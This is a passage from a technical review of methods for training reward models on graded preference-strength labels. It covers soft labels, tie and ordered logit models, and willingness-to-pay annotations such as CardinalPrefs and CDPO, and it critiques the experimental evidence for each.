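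NVIDIA tested its filtering on RewardBench. Keeping the pairs with widely spread labels lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, and then using all the labels instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3%. These tests have the same noise as the others. They also can't show whether a reward model should treat disputed pairs differently, because every RewardBench comparison has one designated winner.

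### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many. Its more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge responses in languages other than English.

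The new guidelines linked each strength label to the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. "Slightly better" meant at most one point, "better" one or two, and "much better" at least two. This gave annotators a shared definition, but it also made the label partly a restatement of the ratings. Weighted kappa after processing was 0.890, again measured on selected labels.

Annotators still used the labels differently across the dataset. In the general, science and code subsets, the most common labels were around "better" in either direction, while in the multilingual subset most preferences were close to zero. Two companies managed the annotators, Scale AI for the first three subsets and Translated for the multilingual one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments than Translated's did, and that the multilingual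 prompts may also have been easier.

Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the HelpSteer2-Preference labels, which cluster near zero, and the code prompts came from the same collection of shared ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss gives more weight to the subsets with stronger labels, even if the underlying preferences are equally strong.

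Wang, Zeng and colleagues adopted the scaled loss because of the earlier results and did not compare it with the other losses again. They also stopped using RewardBench, because the best models exceeded 95% and some of its answers contained clues to whether they were correct. In the math questions, for example, correct and incorrect answers used different formatting. An extended version of NVIDIA's best scaled model had topped RewardBench with 94.1%, but it scored only 70.7% on RM-Bench and 48.0% on RM-Bench's hard subset, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted.

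When the loss was held constant, the choice of training data made a large difference. All the models in this table started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code subsets | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
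| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |

Combining all the subsets gave a lower score on both benchmarks than either of the two separate models. Length affected the English model much more than the multilingual one. The English model rated a short correct answer above a short incorrect one in 84.6% of cases, but above a long incorrect one in only 59.8%. For the multilingual model, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%.

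The multilingual model led the English one by 2.5 points on RM-Bench, but the English model gave better results when used for training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used each model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. Llama's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The scaled loss's lead on RewardBench was only about half as large as the multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench.

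## Learning what the strength labels mean: soft labels and ordinal regression

Developers set Llama 2's margins and HelpSteer2-Preference's weights by hand. They can check a soft label's target probability against data, and ordinal regression learns the meaning of the strength labels during training.

### A finite target for every label

Soft labels use the loss that Christiano and colleagues applied to ties, with a target p for each strength label in place of 0.5:

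loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

Each training step changes Δ in proportion to p − σ(Δ), so the push stops when σ(Δ) = p, at Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). With an ordinary label, p is 1 and no finite difference is large enough. Apple's researchers adopted soft labels in 2024, and Afsharrad and colleagues illustrate the method with these targets:

| Label | Target p | Best-fitting Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
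| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

With this loss, a weak label counts as evidence that the difference is small, which is not true of the margin loss. For a "slightly better" pair, the loss is 0.56 at a difference of 1.10 and rises to 1.26 at a difference of 5.

Soft labels also do better on the earlier example of the spelling mistake and the hidden flaw. Suppose annotators always say "slightly better" about the summaries and "significantly better" about the plans, whichever output they prefer. The clean summary wins 99% of the time and the sound plan 84%, so the fitted differences are 1.1 for the spelling mistake and 1.4 for the flaw, compared with true strengths of 0.5 and 2. The gap between 1.1 and 1.4 is too small, but the flaw correctly has the larger difference, which neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss achieved. However,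 the reward model predicts that the clean summary wins only about 75% of the time, rather than 99%.

### The unbiasedness condition

According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), soft labels produce correct win rates when, for every pair, the average label people would give equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% prefer A, for example, 60% of the labels could be "A is better" (1) and 40% "same" (0.5), which averages 0.8. Ordinary binary labels always meet this condition.

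Graded labels can easily violate it. Suppose 75% of people find A slightly better and 25% find B slightly better. With a target of 0.75 for "slightly better", the labels are 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.625 across annotators. The fitted difference is 0.51 instead of 1.10, because the disagreement counts twice, once in the target and again in the split between annotators.

Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This makes the label a forecast of other people's choices. An annotator who prefers B but expects most people to prefer A would have to answer "A is slightly better", and the summary without the spelling mistake would need the strongest label because nearly everyone would prefer it. The labels could then be well calibrated, but they would no longer measure preference strength.

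A developer could instead set the targets from observed agreement. The retest rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 74% for "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", would give target reward differences of only 1.04 and 0.35. These rates are somewhat too low for this purpose because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. The rates also measure how often people repeat their own choices, and predicting other people's choices would require a second annotator.

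Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce overfitting if the condition holds. They tested this in 2024 on two small language models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a win probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels at random to match it. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
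| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. On new pairs from the training dataset, even the exact probabilities added less than one percentage point. The researchers generated the labels to satisfy the unbiasedness condition, so the experiment shows how useful such labels would be, but not whether people can supply them.

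### Targets from rating gaps

If each output has its own rating, the gap between two ratings can set the target. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used σ(γm), where m is the gap and γ is a tuned constant. With γ = 0.33, gaps of 3 and 9 points give targets of 0.73 and 0.95. The reward difference that best fits each target is γm, so the method treats the ratings as an interval scale of strength and uses the probability only as an intermediate step.

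Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with ordinary DPO and with these soft targets. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the soft targets raised the score from 7.40 to 7.53 when the ratings came from GPT-4, and from 6.49 to 7.23 when they came from Reddit votes. Giving every pair the same soft target reduced the 7.53 to 7.12, so the benefit came from varying the target between pairs. The varied targets also reduced the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy on existing human preference data, from 0.198 to 0.097. None of these experiments tested strength labels from annotators.

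### Models with ties

In Rao and Kupper's model for ties, a judge reports a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than the margin m. In Roger Davidson's 1970 alternative, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The table compares the models when Δ is 1 and two equal outputs would tie half the time.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds of A against B |
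|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73% | – | 27% | 2.7 |
| Rao–Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% | 4.4 |
| Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.7 |

Davidson's model leaves the odds between the two wins unchanged, so a developer who drops the ties can still recover the right Δ. If judges follow Rao and Kupper's model, dropping the ties makes preferences look too strong. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining comparisons then gives a Δ of 1.47 instead of 1. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyzes how using the wrong model biases measured strength and proposes a correction. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) considers both models for ranking whole chatbots, as alternatives to counting a tie as half a win for each side.

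Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, put both tie models into DPO. In their translation experiments, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence. The translations that an automatic metric scored best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two it scored closest formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the trained model worse. Adding them with either tie model did not, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting version. The ties came from a metric, so they may differ from the ties that annotators report.

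Liu, Pan and colleagues object that tie models add a parameter to tune, and that a five-level scale would need still more. This objection is much weaker if training can fit these parameters to the data.

### The ordered logit model

The ordered logit model extends Rao and Kupper's idea to any number of labels. The annotator perceives the true difference Δ plus some logistic noise, and thresholds divide the range of possible perceptions into bands, one for each label. If ζ_k is the upper threshold of label k, counting from the strongest preference for B to the strongest preference for A, then

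P(label k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − Δ)

The probability of a single label is the difference between two neighboring values of this formula. Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A perceived difference between −0.5 and 0.5 produces a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 produces "A is slightly better", and so on.

| Δ | B wins (any strength) | Tie | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
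| 0 | 38% | 24% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 11% | 32% | 50% |

With Δ = 1, for instance, the tie probability is σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) = 0.38 − 0.18 = 0.20. Although 1 lies in the "slightly better" band, the most likely label is "better" because the "better" band is wider.

*Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (Tutz, 1986) extended the Bradley–Terry model to graded comparisons. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) applied the ordered logit model to an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale. The ordered logit model reduces to Bradley–Terry with two labels and to Rao–Kupper with three. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model is not a special case of it.

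The model fitted the secretaries' answers well, with thresholds at ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so the band for a moderate preference was more than three times as wide as that for a mild one. Evenly spaced margins like Llama 2's would have misrepresented how these judges used the labels, though people comparing AI outputs may use them differently. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) learns thresholds in the same way for people who express the strength of a preference as a number of cards.

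### Thresholds for a reward model

Afsharrad and colleagues call their method the first principled mathematical framework for using graded comparisons in reward modeling. The statistical model was already in Tutz's and Agresti's work. The new part is fitting it together with a neural reward model, which has to score outputs that nobody has compared.

Their main loss is −log P(observed label | Δ), where Δ is the reward difference. For the strongest label, this is Llama 2's margin loss with the outer threshold as the margin. Weaker labels also have an upper threshold, so the loss pulls Δ toward the midpoint between the two thresholds. For a "slightly better" label, the loss is 4.0 at Δ = 5 and 1.4 at Δ = 1. The label probabilities add up to 1, which the margin loss does not ensure.

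If annotators label every pair of summaries "slightly better" and every pair of plans "much better", the model with thresholds fixed at the example values estimates differences of 1.0 and 4.4. Their ratio is close to the true ratio of 0.5 to 2. But the model still assumes equal noise, so it predicts that 18% of annotators will prefer the summary with the spelling mistake, when only 1% do. Learning the thresholds can therefore improve estimates of strength but still leave estimates of confidence wrong.

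Afsharrad and colleagues also tested an all-threshold loss, which treats each label as the answers to six yes/no questions. In the example, "slightly better" means that Δ should be above −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and below 1.5 and 3. For each threshold, the loss adds a logistic penalty, −log σ(distance), where the distance is negative if Δ is on the wrong side. A prediction that is several levels off therefore gets a larger penalty than a near miss. This loss doesn't assume a probability for each label.

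Training also needs a limit on the scale of the rewards and thresholds. If the reward model puts every training pair in the right band, scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss. Doubling them in the example changes a Δ of 1 to 2 and the "slightly better" band to between 1 and 3, which raises that label's probability from 24% to 46%. With a perfect fit, the rewards and thresholds would therefore grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Without this penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. Agresti didn't need a penalty because 30 people judged every pair and their disagreements fixed the scale. With one label per pair, the developer's choice of λ helps determine how large the reward differences are.

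The thresholds can also be symmetric, so that "A is better" covers the same range of strengths as "B is better". Afsharrad and colleagues prove that symmetry must hold if swapping the two outputs only reverses the label. Any asymmetry therefore has to come from the order in which annotators see the outputs. They suggest that annotators might be more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism, but that wouldn't make the thresholds asymmetric, because strongly preferring A to B is the same answer as strongly disfavoring B compared with A. A developer who randomizes the order has little reason to use separate thresholds.

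### Mixed results on benchmarks

This table averages Afsharrad and colleagues' 12 benchmark results for each loss (three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks), with the learned thresholds included:

| Loss | Average accuracy | Times best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, separate thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
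| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version did best overall, but the other two methods with learned thresholds did worse than the margin and scaled losses. On RewardBench, the symmetric version ranged from 4.1 points ahead of the best older loss, with Llama on HelpSteer2, to 3.9 points behind it, with Zephyr on the same data.

Random variation in training probably explains part of this. The separate thresholds add only three parameters to a model with billions, yet Mistral's RM-Bench accuracy fell from 64.7% to 58.0% with them. Afsharrad and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

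### Predicting the strength label

A more direct test is whether the reward model can predict how strongly annotators prefer an output. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, Afsharrad and colleagues report about 55% exact accuracy on a seven-level scale, and 85% within one level. They also used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep. On the 448 pairs of the HelpSteer2 test set, the model predicted the exact level for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%.

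About 22% of NVIDIA's combined HelpSteer2 labels were ties. If the test set has a similar share, always predicting a tie would give the exact label about as often, and would often be within one level because the labels cluster near zero. The reward model has learned something about strength, but it predicts the exact label only moderately more often than this baseline.

The older losses did worse, and none was exactly right in more than 16.1% of cases with thresholds fitted after training. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting thresholds afterwards cannot replace learning them during training. However, they fitted those thresholds to the reward models' own training pairs. An overfitted reward model gives larger differences on familiar pairs than on new ones, so the thresholds would be too wide for the test set. The margin loss's exact accuracy did fall from 29.2% on the training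 pairs to 16.1% on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds to a separate set of pairs would have made the comparison fairer.

### Smaller errors on a smaller scale

In one analysis, Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama on HelpSteer2 and found that plain Bradley–Terry misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, while the symmetric version of the ordered logit model misranked 282. This is a large improvement, but the second error count is hard to reconcile with the main results. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so 282 errors imply that the ordered logit model is about 91% accurate, but its accuracy in the main results is 84.3%. The benchmark's average weights some categories more heavily than a raw count does, which could explain part of the gap.

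When the models ranked the wrong output higher, its average lead in reward was 3.83 under plain Bradley–Terry and 0.50 under the ordered logit model, a drop of 87%. Afsharrad and colleagues infer that the ordered logit model errs mostly on ambiguous pairs. But dividing every reward by eight would shrink every error by 87.5% without changing any rankings. The ordered logit model has a penalty on its thresholds that keeps its rewards small, and plain Bradley–Terry has no such penalty. The largest errors also fell by a factor of eight, from about 20 to about 2.5, as they would under a change of scale.

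The scale does matter if a developer reads reward differences as probabilities. A difference of 3.83 in favor of the wrong output implies 98% confidence in that output, while a difference of 0.50 implies 62%. Dividing the Bradley–Terry scores by a constant chosen on held-out data might correct much of this overconfidence. Showing that the remaining errors are less serious would require dividing each error by the typical reward difference of the model that made it.

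### Tests with damaged labels

Afsharrad and colleagues damaged the training labels in two ways. In one test, they moved labels up or down one level at random. In the other, they replaced labels with random ones. These are the RewardBench averages for the symmetric version:

| Share of labels damaged | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
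| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

They describe the one-level moves as systematic, like those of an annotator who always overstates preferences, and say the learned thresholds absorb the bias. But the moves went in both directions with equal probability, so there was little overall bias to absorb. A one-level move also can't reverse the winner. It can only turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better".

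The result suggests that benchmark accuracy barely depends on fine distinctions in strength. Accuracy was just as high when every label had moved by a level, so the ordered logit model's advantage on these benchmarks may have little to do with measuring strength more precisely. Accuracy also rose by 3.8 points when the share of damaged labels increased from 75% to 100%, another sign of how much the results vary by chance. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't run the older losses on damaged labels, so the tests can't show that learned thresholds make training more robust.

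### A distribution over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability distribution over grades. Its reward model takes one output at a time and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for those digits. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a grade drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

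This lets strength and confidence differ. If one summary certainly deserves a 7 and the other a 6, the average gap is 1 and the first always wins. If one plan is equally likely to deserve a 9 or a 5, and the other a 6 or a 2, the average gap is 3 but the first wins only 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent both pairs correctly.

Training only on which output was preferred doesn't teach the model these distributions. The loss rewards moving the winner's grades toward 9 and the loser's toward 1, even when the true difference is small. The paper therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual outputs, which steer the grades toward 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these labels roughly halved the calibration error for predicting the three quality levels, from 10.6% to 5.2%, but lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%.

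Without the quality labels, the method beat a plain Bradley–Terry model of the same size by 1.1 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks. In a role-playing test, it scored 68.1% overall, compared with 67.9% for the baseline that the paper calls Bradley–Terry "with margin". Adding the quality labels raised the method's score to 70.2%.

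## Willingness to pay for a better answer

Models that learn the meaning of strength labels still have to infer the distances between those labels. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proposes measuring distance directly in money, by asking annotators the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Five dollars is five times one dollar, so the answers would be cardinal from the start, provided that people can put a price on a better answer.

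### The impossibility result

The case for asking about money rests on the proof, mentioned in the first section, that ordinal data cannot in general identify the best model. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that respond identically to all prompts but two. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B writes the better poem. A nurse and a poet agree about which responses are better, but they value the improvements differently:

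| | Value of A's better medical answer | Value of B's better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 1 | A |
| Poet | 1 | 10 | B |

The proof has three steps:

1. The nurse and the poet both prefer A's medical answer and B's poem, and they agree about every other pair of responses to the same prompt. Their comparisons therefore produce identical datasets, however many pairs they judge.
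2. An algorithm that receives identical data and the same two candidate models has to choose the same model for both people.
3. If it chooses A, it fails the poet. If it chooses B, it fails the nurse.

This applies to every training method, present or future, that uses only such comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preference as the developer's own, so the nurse and the poet stand for two possible developers whose data look the same, not for two people whose disagreement has to be settled.

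The problem arises only when no available model produces both the better medical answer and the better poem. To show that such conflicts occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during DPO training and found that the loss on 27% of them rose above its starting value. This is weak evidence of conflict, because the loss on a held-out pair can also rise if its label is wrong or if training generalizes badly.

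### Lotteries and choices between whole models

The proof covers only some kinds of ordinal data. It excludes choices between two whole models, which are also ordinal comparisons and would directly distinguish the nurse from the poet. However, Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

Lotteries are another way to get cardinal information from choices, and economists have used them to measure utility since the 1940s. Suppose the nurse values a dangerous medical answer at 0 and a correct one at 10. If the nurse is indifferent between getting a vague answer for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the correct answer and a 30% chance of the dangerous one, the vague answer must be worth 7.

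The proof still holds for lotteries over the answers to a single prompt, because the poet might value the same three answers at 0, 0.7 and 1 and would then be indifferent to the same gamble. The lottery has to involve both prompts. The nurse would give up the better poem for anything above a 10% chance of the better medical answer, while the poet would not give it up even if the better medical answer were certain. In practice, the chance that balances a dangerous error against a spelling mistake might be a fraction of a percent, and people handle such small probabilities badly.

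The proof assumes that people never contradict themselves. If they sometimes do, that noise could also supply the missing information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the nurse would pick the better medical answer more consistently than the poet, so that answer's win rate would differ between them. But this inference assumes equal noise, and that assumption fails for the spelling mistake and the hidden flaw.

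A developer can also assume that the same preferences apply across prompts. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) models people as choosing by a weighted sum of features, with weights that vary symmetrically around an average. Its method recovers the average weights from binary choices, up to a common scale that doesn't affect which model is best. For example, a developer can learn how people trade accuracy against style from choices between an accurate answer and a well-written one to the same prompt, then apply that trade-off to other prompts. The developer must either assume that accuracy matters as much in a trivia question as in a medical one or include a feature that captures the difference.

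### What CardinalPrefs asked

Whitfill and Slocum released their willingness-to-pay data as CardinalPrefs, which covers more than 25,000 response pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. The five annotators they hired were undergraduates and freelancers with experience of similar work. The annotators reported that naming an amount made each item take roughly 6–10% longer.

Annotators stated the highest price at which they would still be happy to buy the better response, though nobody actually paid. At any higher price, they were supposed to prefer keeping the money. The paper is inconsistent about whether annotators had a fixed budget. One figure shows them dividing a fixed budget among all the prompts, but the conclusion lists fixed budgets as future work, and the appendix mentions no budget in its account of the instructions.

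Whitfill and Slocum also tried giving a reference improvement the value 1 and asking annotators to value other improvements relative to it. Their dataset includes these answers alongside the monetary ones. Valuing improvements relative to a reference is magnitude estimation, which failed the tests of ratio judgment when linguists used it for the acceptability of sentences.

Each training pair has a payment from only one annotator. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time. They earned about $15 an hour plus a bonus for agreeing with each other, and the bonus gave annotators with unusual preferences a reason to hide them.

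Whitfill and Slocum show one randomly chosen example with a low value and one with a high value. The low value, 0.13, is for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family". The high value, 6.34, is for a list of common data structures instead of "#NAME?". That is a spreadsheet error code, so it may have replaced a real answer when somebody opened the data in a spreadsheet. The annotator was right to value the list highly, but the example shows little about how people price ordinary mistakes.

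### The squared-error loss

If w is the stated payment and Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the other response's, the loss is

loss = (Δ − w)²

Each training step changes Δ in proportion to w − Δ. With a payment of 2, training moves the rewards apart if they differ by less than 2 and closer together if they differ by more. Whitfill and Slocum also apply this loss to DPO's reward difference, which comes from the language model's own probabilities, and call the result cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO).

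If annotators' payments match their impressions, the loss's best-fitting reward differences for the spelling mistake and the hidden flaw are the true strengths, 0.5 and 2. An annotator who mistakenly prefers the flawed plan offers to pay for that plan, and the payment counts as negative, so noise cancels out in the average.

But the reward difference no longer indicates confidence. Putting these differences into the logistic function gives predicted win rates of 62% for the clean summary and 88% for the sound plan, when the true rates are 99% and 84%. Large payments also have a lot of influence. An annotator who types 50 instead of 5 makes the initial push ten times as strong, whereas under Bradley–Terry no pair's push can exceed 1.

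Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given enough data, maximizing the average reward learned from payments selects the preferred model. They assume that the payments are accurate and that the value of a dollar stays constant.

### Two checks on the payments

The payments clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, with thinner tails. Whitfill and Slocum treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry, but that model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair. It makes no prediction about how strengths vary from pair to pair, which depends on the pairs the developer happened to collect.

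The other check compared reward differences with stated payments on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 56% lower for CDPO than for DPO. Part of this gap comes from the training, because CDPO minimizes this same error while DPO is trained without the payment amounts. The measure also penalizes differences in scale. If a model's reward differences were always twice the payments, it would rank the pairs perfectly by strength of preference, but its error would be as large as that of a model that always predicted zero.

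A fairer test would first multiply DPO's differences by the constant that best fits the payments. Even then, CDPO might do better only because it had learned the typical size of a payment. Training another model with the same squared-error loss, but with each pair's payment replaced by the average, would show how much the individual amounts contribute.

### From three prompts to a trained chatbot

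Whitfill and Slocum's most informative experiment uses pairs of models that differ on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. Annotators compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then chose a model. Whitfill and Slocum used DPO and CDPO to set a single number, one model's share in a mixture of the two, and checked whether the chosen model got more than half.

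With one response per model and prompt, DPO favors the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO favors the model with the larger total payment. Suppose an annotator would pay 5 for the first model's advantage on one of three prompts and 1 for the second model's advantage on each of the other two. DPO favors the second model by two wins to one, and CDPO favors the first by 5 to 2.

CDPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, which adds up to more than 48 because a tie between the models counted as right for both methods. There appear to have been 12 such ties. Without them, CDPO was right in 32 cases and DPO in 4.

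This suggests that stated payments contain information about the strength of preferences that wins don't, and that payments for separate improvements roughly add up. The gap may be somewhat too large, though, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results. If the same annotators priced the responses and chose the models, some may also have added up their own amounts before choosing.

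Whitfill and Slocum also ran a larger test with preferences simulated by a reward model. They gave CDPO the exact reward difference for each pair and gave DPO only its sign, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with a large reward difference. These results show how much perfect strength labels would help, but human payments are much noisier.

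Whitfill and Slocum then trained the same language model on CardinalPrefs. Each result except the last is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the preferred response.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
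| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

They conclude that CDPO gets more of the important cases right, while DPO's training goes toward style. The pattern fits that explanation, but neither method did much better overall on the held-out pairs than the 50% expected from guessing, and both did worse than guessing on differences of substance. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they could come from as few as nine pairs. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so the gap of 2.1 points could be due to chance.

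The results also depend heavily on τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

| τ | DPO, all pairs | CDPO, all pairs | DPO, weighted by payment | CDPO, weighted by payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum describe CDPO's advantage as robust, and CDPO scored higher than DPO on the payment-weighted measure at every setting. But at τ = 0.25 both models ranked the wrong response higher in about two thirds of cases, which suggests a problem with the training or the test. CDPO also differs from DPO in both loss and data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Squared error alone is unlikely to explain an improvement, because it did worse than Bradley–Terry in the Skywork comparison, but testing this would require a control with equal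 payments.

The August 2025 paper appears to have no revised version or published reply. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback richer than binary choices, describes this literature as fragmented, with unclear links between the kind of feedback, the training method and the evaluation.

### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism

Economists usually try to tie the amounts people state to real purchases. The standard procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964, works on the same principle as the matching probabilities in the confidence experiments. A participant states the most they would pay for an item, and a computer then draws a random price. If that price is no higher than the stated amount, the participant buys the item at that price, and otherwise they buy nothing.

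Suppose the item is worth $4 to the participant and all prices from $0 to $10 are equally likely. A participant who states $6 has to buy at a price of $5 and loses a dollar. One who states $2 misses the chance to buy at $3. As with matching probabilities, honesty pays best:

| Stated amount | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| $2 | $0.60 |
| $4 | $0.80 |
| $5 | $0.75 |
| $6 | $0.60 |

As with quadratic scoring rules, small errors cost participants little. Overstating the value by a dollar costs five cents on average. Answers can also depend on features of the procedure that should make no difference. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing evidence that stated amounts depend on the distribution of random prices. In *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, the highest possible price influenced sellers' asking prices.

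The mechanism needs a real item to sell. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, used the mechanism in northern Ghana to measure demand for clean drinking water technology. Weber (2012) notes that experimenters often use it to price lottery tickets, which they can easily hand over.

An annotator has no reason to buy a chatbot's answer to a stranger's question, and can already read both answers without paying. A developer could instead sell users a week's access to one model in place of another. These real purchases would measure preferences between whole models, but they wouldn't produce a payment for each pair of responses.

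### Hypothetical bias

People tend to state higher amounts when they don't have to pay. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum defend their unpaid questions by citing a 2005 review in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared stated and actual payments in 28 studies (*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*). The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, up to 25.

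Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the amount. In their basic model, a stated payment of $7.18 corresponds to an actual payment of $3.89, and a stated $26.55 corresponds to $10.24. The larger stated amount is 3.7 times the smaller one, but the larger actual amount is only 2.6 times the smaller one. If annotators exaggerate in this way, a reward model trained on their stated payments will overvalue large improvements relative to small ones. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor, such as 1.35, would do no harm because it would leave the best model unchanged. Some of the increase in bias may be a statistical artifact, because unusually high stated amounts are more likely to contain upward errors.

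Overstatement looks smaller for ordinary consumer goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%. It rose by about 0.02% for each extra dollar of a product's value, an effect not clearly different from zero. Asking people directly for a price was more accurate than inferring it from their choices between products, which supports the direct question in CardinalPrefs. Overstatement was greater for specialty goods, which people take more trouble to choose.

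Reviews that extend beyond consumer goods report larger biases. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* and found that stated payments averaged 3.2 times actual ones. Their pooled estimate of the ratio of average stated to average actual payments was 1.79. They warn that many of the studies used different designs for the stated and actual payments. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two.

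Researchers can reduce the bias by warning respondents about it beforehand or by adjusting for how certain they are of their answers. In nine studies that reported results with and without such corrections, Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.18 with them and 2.66 without. A warning would be easy to add to an annotation interface, but measuring the remaining bias for AI responses would require observing real payments for them.

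### Insensitivity to scope

A cardinal scale also requires payments to grow in proportion to the size of an improvement. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

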